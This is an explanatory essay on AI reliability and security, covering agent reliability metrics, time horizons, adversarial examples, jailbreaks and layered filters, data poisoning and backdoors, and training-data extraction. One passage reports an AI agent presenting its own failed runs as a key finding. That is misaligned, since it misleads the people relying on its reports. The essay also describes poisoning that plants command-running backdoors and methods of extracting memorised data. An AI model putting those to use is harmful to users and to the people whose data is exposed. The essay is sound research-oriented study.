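All of these measurements come from one body of cases, and the hospital may use the assistant on another. Let P be the distribution of cases in training and Q the distribution in use. Let x be a patient's notes, y the right dose, f_θ the model with weights θ, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. Training tries to make the expected loss under P small:

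L_P(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

The patients experience the expected loss under Q:

L_Q(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

When P and Q differ, a small L_P guarantees nothing about L_Q without some assumption about how they differ. Suppose 95% of the training cases are adults and 5% are children. Model A gets 2% of the adults and 20% of the children wrong, so its overall error rate is 2.9%. On a children's ward, the same model's error rate is 20%.

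Distributionally robust optimisation is one proposed remedy. It chooses the weights that do best under the worst distribution in some set U around the training data:

min over θ of max over Q in U of L_Q(θ)

Suppose model B has an error rate of 4% on adults and 8% on children, or 4.2% overall. Ordinary training selects model A because its overall error rate is lower. If U, the set of shifts the robust method considers, includes the children's ward, that method selects B, because B's worst-case error rate is 8% and A's is 20%. Yuan and colleagues counted this among the methods with strong theoretical guarantees, but the guarantees cover only the shifts in U, so they don't apply to the children's ward if somebody leaves it out. If U is very wide, the model becomes less accurate on common patients because its training also accounts for patients it will never see.

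Their 2022 roadmap listed three open problems in this area, which have fared differently.

Researchers still cannot say in general which shifts a model can learn to handle. If two wards differ only in their mix of patients, reweighting the training cases may be enough. If a new guideline changes the right dose for identical notes, the old data do not contain the answer. The problem is probably harder for agents, because they can encounter almost any web page, tool or instruction. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question which changes are realistic and informative enough to test.

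Another problem was how to train for robustness when the data isn't labelled by environment, such as by hospital. One version of the robust method needs no environment labels. It lets U contain every reweighting of the training cases that multiplies a case's weight by at most 20, so the worst distribution consists of the 5% of cases with the highest loss. Those cases might be the children, but they might also be notes with a mistyped dose, and training would then focus most on learning those errors. Developers of large models seem mostly to have avoided the problem by training on ever broader data, so that fewer cases are new. That helps, but it doesn't show a hospital whether the training data covers its own patients.

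Realistic testing has advanced furthest. Testers can now create different environments themselves instead of having to find labelled data from several. Rabanser and colleagues renamed an agent's tools and altered data formats, so they knew which change had caused any drop in performance. Most models coped so well that the test hardly distinguished between them. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the shifts that agents meet in practice.

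### Fifteen models, five runs each

Those changes were part of a larger study at Princeton. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, found four recurring dimensions, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating the same task | Outcome; kinds of action; order of actions; cost |
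| Robustness | Faults and changes that no attacker designed | Accuracy after tool faults, after format changes and after rewording, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well stated confidence tracks success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Broken rules and their consequences | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take p̂, the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in every run scores 1, and one that it solves in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A task that it fails every time also scores 1, as when an assistant always gives the same wrong dose. They did this deliberately, to separate consistency from accuracy, but it means that nobody should read the metric alone. Using only five runs also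 slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but will average 0.2.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. They also had agents attempt five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were.

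Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

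Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

A model that is always right is also always consistent, so one might object that reliability is just capability under another name. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect. However, their metrics depend on accuracy more than they suggest. If an agent always states its average accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.05 when that accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, even though the agent is no better at identifying which answers are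 likely to be wrong. Greater accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score by itself, which makes the small improvement more striking.

The study is narrow. Each τ-bench result is based on only 26 tasks, so a single task can change it by almost four percentage points. Each set of tasks also used only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold can change the results. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. A hospital would need to test the assistant it buys in its own software environment.

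Rabanser and colleagues suggest that each organisation set its own minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to meet before it moves from a pilot to real work. Even without common levels, this goes well beyond the agendas' general calls for reliable systems, because a buyer could already write one of these metrics into a contract.

### Does reliability need built-in symbols?

Yuan and colleagues attributed models' unreliability to the neglect of domain knowledge, gave GPT-3 as an example, and wrote that a robust and powerful model "must have" a mechanism for manipulating symbols. Unlike a neural network, which has no written rules, such a mechanism applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as algebra software does when it solves an equation.

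Models have since become more powerful without becoming correspondingly robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment work, the data-driven approach that the roadmap considered inadequate. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. It also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. So a model does not need a built-in symbolic mechanism to be good at abstract reasoning.

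Yet the same model completed fewer than half of the ShellBench tasks in all three runs. This may not show that the roadmap was right even about robustness, because many of the failures don't look like failures of logic. The agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and the hard part there was probably noticing that the errand mattered.

Explicit rules help when they are applied outside the model. For example, a proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If a model finds a valid proof 70% of the time and makes five independent attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. Without the checker, the user has no easy way to tell which of the five proofs to trust.

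A hospital could apply the same idea by having an ordinary program reject any dose above a limit per kilogram of body weight. This would catch most tenfold errors, whatever their cause, but it would not detect that the weight belonged to another patient. Lean similarly cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Exact rules can therefore make a system more reliable, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, but only for the parts of a task that someone can specify exactly.

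### Work that an employer would accept

Most office work has no proof checker, so someone has to judge the result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

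In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Someone reading such a report quickly might well believe it.

The November update covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

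Unlike the Princeton metrics, Epoch's comparison includes a threshold for good enough work. But the threshold reflects only one employer's standard, and the scores measure the quality of the work rather than how much it varies between runs. The average may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

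Some users report otherwise. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, argues that the model's remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". In one of its examples, Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard into a game console on the first attempt. This is strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of reliability, because one success doesn't show how often other users would get the same result.

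### Success half the time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate.

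In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the longest time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises above 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that a leading model of late 2025 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 95% gives a horizon of about two minutes. This extrapolation is crude, and today's models are much stronger, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. An average success rate of 50% also doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. A model with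 that average could solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it could have an even chance on each task and solve only 3% of them five times in a row.

Estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them.

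The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could finish in two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At 80% success, the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast for whole jobs, but it does not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because messy work inside a company is a different and probably harder test.

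A 50% success rate is more useful when the results are easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent work on a 27-hour task, discard the result if it fails and still save a lot of time overall. A hospital saves almost no time if a pharmacist has to recalculate every dose to find the wrong ones.

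## Robustness against deliberate attack on a model's inputs

A model's average success rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show how well it will do when an attacker picks inputs to make it fail. Suppose the hospital's assistant also reads scans and gets one in a thousand wrong. Such a scan will seldom turn up by chance, but somebody who has learned to construct one can submit it whenever they like. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that attackers can often reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even on tasks where it normally beats people.

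### Small changes and a limit on them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, an altered photograph of a dog looks unchanged to a person, but the model now labels it an aeroplane.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A "white-box" attacker can see the model's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Yuan and colleagues explain why the threat model also has to limit what the attacker can do. Someone allowed to redraw a whole picture could turn a dog into an aeroplane, and "aeroplane" would then be the correct answer. The attacker in this section changes only the inputs to a model in use; planting material in its training data is a different threat.

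Researchers have mostly studied one set of images, CIFAR-10, and one limit on how much an attacker may change them. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

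### Training on the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a single objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that both come from.
- S is the set of permitted changes, and δ is one of them.
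- L, θ and E are again the loss, the model's weights and the average, here over images.

In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the permitted change to this image that does the most damage. In the outer part (min), the developer chooses weights that keep that damage small on average. Distributionally robust optimisation also has this min-max structure, but its worst case is a different mix of patients rather than a separate change to each image.

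In practice, the training algorithm alters an image in a series of small steps that each increase the model's loss, pulling the image back whenever it leaves S. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the altered image its original label. With the usual ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

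If the loss on an image is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack on that image can succeed. But a search for the change that raises the loss most may not find it. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached similar losses each time. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same general type would do little better. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and they concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

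### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training produces a model that known attacks often fail to fool. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a stronger result for a smoothed classifier, g, which can be built from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

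The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length means ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could move one colour value by 163 levels, or a hundred of them by 16 levels each, without changing the answer.

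Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof relies on the large overlap between the old and new clouds, which prevents the leading answer from losing all its votes at once. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can cut the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. A change of length 0.64 can cut it to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds at that length.

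The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant within R, and that answer may be wrong. It applies to g, not f, so the hospital would have to run the model many times on each scan. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates it from samples, and the guarantee then holds with high probability rather than certainty. It guarantees nothing beyond R, and Cohen and colleagues proved that p_A and p_B alone can't support a larger radius.

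It also covers only changes that are small by this measure. Rotating a scan by a few degrees can change thousands of values by large amounts. Even the usual limit for CIFAR-10 allows changes that are too large, because changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives a length of about 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example.

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

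### The leaderboard since 2022

The 2022 roadmap reported that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was under 67%, even for large networks trained with up to 100 million extra images. Yuan and colleagues took that figure from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, where a model by Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images now ranks first with 73.71%. An undefended network on the same list classifies 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack. A network from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues scores 44%, so their defence has held up fairly well, but researchers have taken years to add another 30 points.

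Progress on the leaderboard has also stopped for now. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended models on this track, none from after 2024. Work continues elsewhere. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised defence, against a previous best of 71.29% for that kind of model. It used a version of the test designed for such defences, so the result does not show that the model would top the main leaderboard.

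RobustBench also shows how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's robustness. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and lists the result beside the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for that model. One model scored 75.28% on the fixed set, which would have put it first, but stronger attacks brought it down to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who study them and adapt. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most defences without a proof of robustness had already failed in this way. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

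A proof avoids this problem but can come with lower accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network that is provably correct on 32% of the images at 8/255. The attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, close to the proven figure, but the network gets only 45% of ordinary images right.

Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared each one with undefended models, which papers on defences rarely do. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The top robust model classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, so it made more than twelve times as many errors (about 6.3% against 0.5%). Some of this difference comes from the design of the networks and not from the defence. Still, a hospital using a robust model would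 face the extra errors every day, even if nobody ever attacked it.

More computing power probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Their best model used over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

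In a small study, they also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people too would reach only about 90% accuracy. In the remaining 10%, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, one image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them. So 100% is the wrong target, because a model that agrees with people on these images is marked wrong.

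Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose an explanation for why progress is so slow. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of images, and any picture of a dog has one close by.

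CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, had the same problem, and its figure was as high for a string of gibberish as for a real description. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, although even the best had far too many. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because adversarial training might change both robustness and the number of directions without one causing the other. Researchers can at least measure these directions to study what happens inside a model when an adversarial example fools it, which Yuan and colleagues listed as an open question.

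### Why text is different

For images, people can mostly agree on whether an attack succeeded, measure how often attacks succeed, and improve that rate. Nobody has said what rate is good enough or who must reach it, but three of the four conditions for a concrete problem are close to met. Most of this does not hold for language models.

Yuan and colleagues extended the definition to text by requiring that human readers not notice the change. That works for misspellings, which can cause errors in some language models. But text has no natural measure of distance that tracks meaning. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character but multiplies the dose by ten, and the assistant should respond to the difference. Rewording the whole note, however, may change nothing important.

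The more basic difficulty concerns what counts as a failure. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so an attacker who alters a picture of a dog must leave it looking like a dog. Most attacks on chatbots are jailbreaks, inputs written to get a model to produce content that its safeguards should block. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a jailbreak has no such constraint. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, any text that gets it to do so is a successful attack, however long or strange.

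Mądry's objective shows how little carries over:

| Term | Image classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| y, the correct answer | One label | Many acceptable replies |
| S, the permitted changes | Up to 8 levels per colour value | Any text at all |
| L, the loss | A formula | A judgement about harm |
| The search for the worst δ | Small steps that raise the loss | No small steps, because words are discrete |

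If the weights are public, the attacker can alter the model as well as its inputs. Rando and colleagues note that this would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can make their own copy fail. For a chatbot it is a threat, because the attacker wants the harmful answer and doesn't care whether the model is still good at anything else.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks and defences for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the equivalent problem for images, which remains unsolved after a decade. They make the same case for prompt injection, data poisoning and unlearning. The full title of their paper states that the field is not making any progress, but in the text they warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce any.

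Language models are harder to defend than image models because developers can't find the strongest attack. Automatic search beats human attackers on images, so developers can train and test against something close to the worst case. But skilled people still find attacks on language models that automatic methods miss. Developers therefore train against known attacks or add filters, and can't calculate how much protection these measures provide.

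Evaluation is harder because someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is useless. A defence can also score almost perfectly if its output filter resembles the judge, because both miss the same harmful replies. Human judges have difficulty too, since few people know whether a given set of bomb instructions would work. Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model could block every attack by refusing every request. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may be out of date within months.

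Rando and colleagues answer several objections. One is that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They largely accept this, but reply that without progress on small, well-defined problems there is little hope for the large, vague ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than classify everything correctly. They answer that a model can express the same knowledge in many forms, and that a user can split a harmful question into parts that each look harmless.

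The strongest objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of the average attack, but they see barely any improvement against the worst one. How much that matters depends on the harm the attack could cause.

Every improvement in a model's average robustness to attacks helps a company keep casual users from obtaining dangerous advice, because most people give up after a few tries. But it does little to stop a determined expert who needs only one success.

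### Filters around the model

Companies increasingly add safeguards around a model instead of relying on its training alone. An input classifier reads each request and blocks suspicious ones. The model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests, responds to the rest, and an output classifier checks each reply before the user sees it.

Three layers stop more attacks than one if their chances of failure are independent. If a disguised request has a one in ten chance of passing each layer, one request in a thousand gets through all three. But an attacker can usually recognise a success, so 1,000 different tries would give a 63% chance of at least one. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the filters. The layers may also not be independent if all three come from one pretrained model.

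Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from the rules, and trained classifiers on the examples. Human testers then spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that would make the model answer most of the forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

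A later version increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A hospital that asks 10,000 questions a day would get about 38 extra refusals a day, and probably more, since clinicians ask about poisons and overdoses more often than most people do. However, the long human test was of the early version, and researchers assessed the later one with automated attacks, so the evidence that the system is strong and the evidence that its drawbacks are small come from different versions.

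Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layered systems have clear benefits for users. They worry that these systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test rigorously, and that weaknesses will stay hidden until someone exploits them. The concern is fair, but it is a reason to give outside testers better access rather than to remove the filters.

### The same words from two people

Some harmful requests can get past filters without any disguise. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words. Neither request contains a manipulation that adversarial training could correct, and a classifier that uses only the text must treat them the same way.

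The best such a classifier can do is to weigh the two mistakes. Let p be the share of people sending these words who intend harm, H the cost of answering one of them, and B the cost of refusing one legitimate user. Refusing is better on average when

pH > (1 − p)B

If one sender in 10,000 intends harm, refusal makes sense only when a harmful answer is at least about 10,000 times as bad as an unhelpful refusal. The assistant should probably answer a question about a lethal dose that anyone can look up in a reference book. It should refuse to give detailed help with a biological weapon, even though this will deny help to some genuine researchers. For requests between these extremes, the decision depends on the share of senders who intend harm and how much harm an answer could do, and nobody knows either precisely.

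The hospital's assistant has an advantage over a public chatbot because clinicians log in and the assistant can take their roles into account. It could answer the toxicologist but refer the same question to a pharmacist if it came from a reception desk. An attacker would then try to obtain a toxicologist's password, and a real toxicologist covering a shift on a borrowed account would get no answer.

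## Security of training data: poisoning, memorisation and deletion

A hospital can control who uses its AI assistant and filter what they type, but the model has already learned from its training data. Those data may include documents that an attacker planted, patients' phone numbers, or facts that somebody now wants removed.

Security engineers usually try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, integrity means that nobody changes data or behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when people need it. An assistant that recites one patient's notes to another breaches confidentiality. Data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the model misbehaves, attacks integrity if the assistant then recommends wrong doses, and availability if it produces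 only nonsense. A deletion request mostly concerns confidentiality, because the person wants the model to be unable to reveal something.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present. A backdoored assistant might work normally for months and then fail when a note contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor, because the testers don't know the phrase.

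The attacker's task is an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

max over P in 𝒫 of A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) = argmin over θ of L(θ; D ∪ P)

- D is the clean training data, and P is the set of planted documents.
- 𝒫 contains every set the attacker could plant, such as all sets of at most 250 documents.
- L is the ordinary training loss, and θ*(P) is the model that results from training on both D and P.
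- A measures how well that model does what the attacker wants, which usually includes behaving normally when the trigger is absent.

In data poisoning, the developer unknowingly carries out the inner optimisation for the attacker by training the model, whereas in adversarial training the developer works against the attacker. Solving the attacker's full problem exactly would require training a new model for every candidate set of documents, so researchers test a few fixed designs instead. If 250 documents are enough in a study, a better design might need fewer.

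### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, since the attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same share of a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

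The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

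The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
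| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

The gap widens as datasets grow. In a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, 0.0035% would be about 270,000 documents. Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that size, so 250 documents may not be enough there, but their results show no sign of the required number rising.

The likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learns about it. Larger models also learn more from each example. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that damage to a model's general quality grows roughly as C·sᵃ, where s is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. Adding clean data therefore protects against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse, but probably not against one who wants a backdoor.

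Gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

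Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of up to 4 billion parameters and a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on about 10% with another. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single run. The gibberish experiment produced a much larger effect with a tenth as many documents, so the number needed probably depends heavily on the behaviour.

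Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that a larger model kept less of a planted preference for one company over its rival. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept under 15%. The two results may be compatible, because a preference can affect many ordinary answers, which gives fine-tuning a chance to change it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until someone uses the trigger.

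Graf and colleagues also estimated that about 0.13% of the documents in a large public web crawl could carry planted comments through the usual cleaning steps and into a training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up about 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set.

According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defenders can remove suspicious documents before training, reduce the influence of unreliable ones during it, or look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. All three are hard at this scale. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 planted documents still lets 250 through. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that publishing the training data doesn't solve the problem, because there is too much to inspect in enough depth. Standard capability tests don't help either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned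 models did about as well as clean ones.

Researchers can define and measure a backdoor they planted themselves, but a hospital that buys a model has no comparable test because it doesn't know what trigger to look for.

### Text that comes back out

A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone can recover that text from the model. Some memorisation is harmless or necessary, such as memorising how words are spelled. The privacy risk comes mainly from text that appeared in very few documents, such as someone's home address.

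In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that a large model can memorise some of its training text even if, on average, it predicts new text nearly as well. Because of that small average difference, the common view in 2020 was that large models memorised hardly anything. They generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised, mostly because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than expected from another measure of likelihood. OpenAI helped to check the samples against the training data. More than 600 were word-for-word copies, including one that contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

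Membership inference is a related but weaker attack. The attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. This can be harmful by itself. If a developer trained a model on the records of an HIV clinic, learning that a patient's note was among them reveals that patient's diagnosis.

Recent measurements show how uneven memorisation is. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

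p = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

Here z₁ to z₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage. Even if the model gives every token a 90% chance, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A high value of p is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, and Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Even when the average rate of memorisation is low, a model may still have memorised a particular author's book or patient's records.

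Commercial systems have extra safeguards, which do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. When simply asked to continue the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same Harry Potter book. The other two refused such requests. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures do not show how current systems behave.

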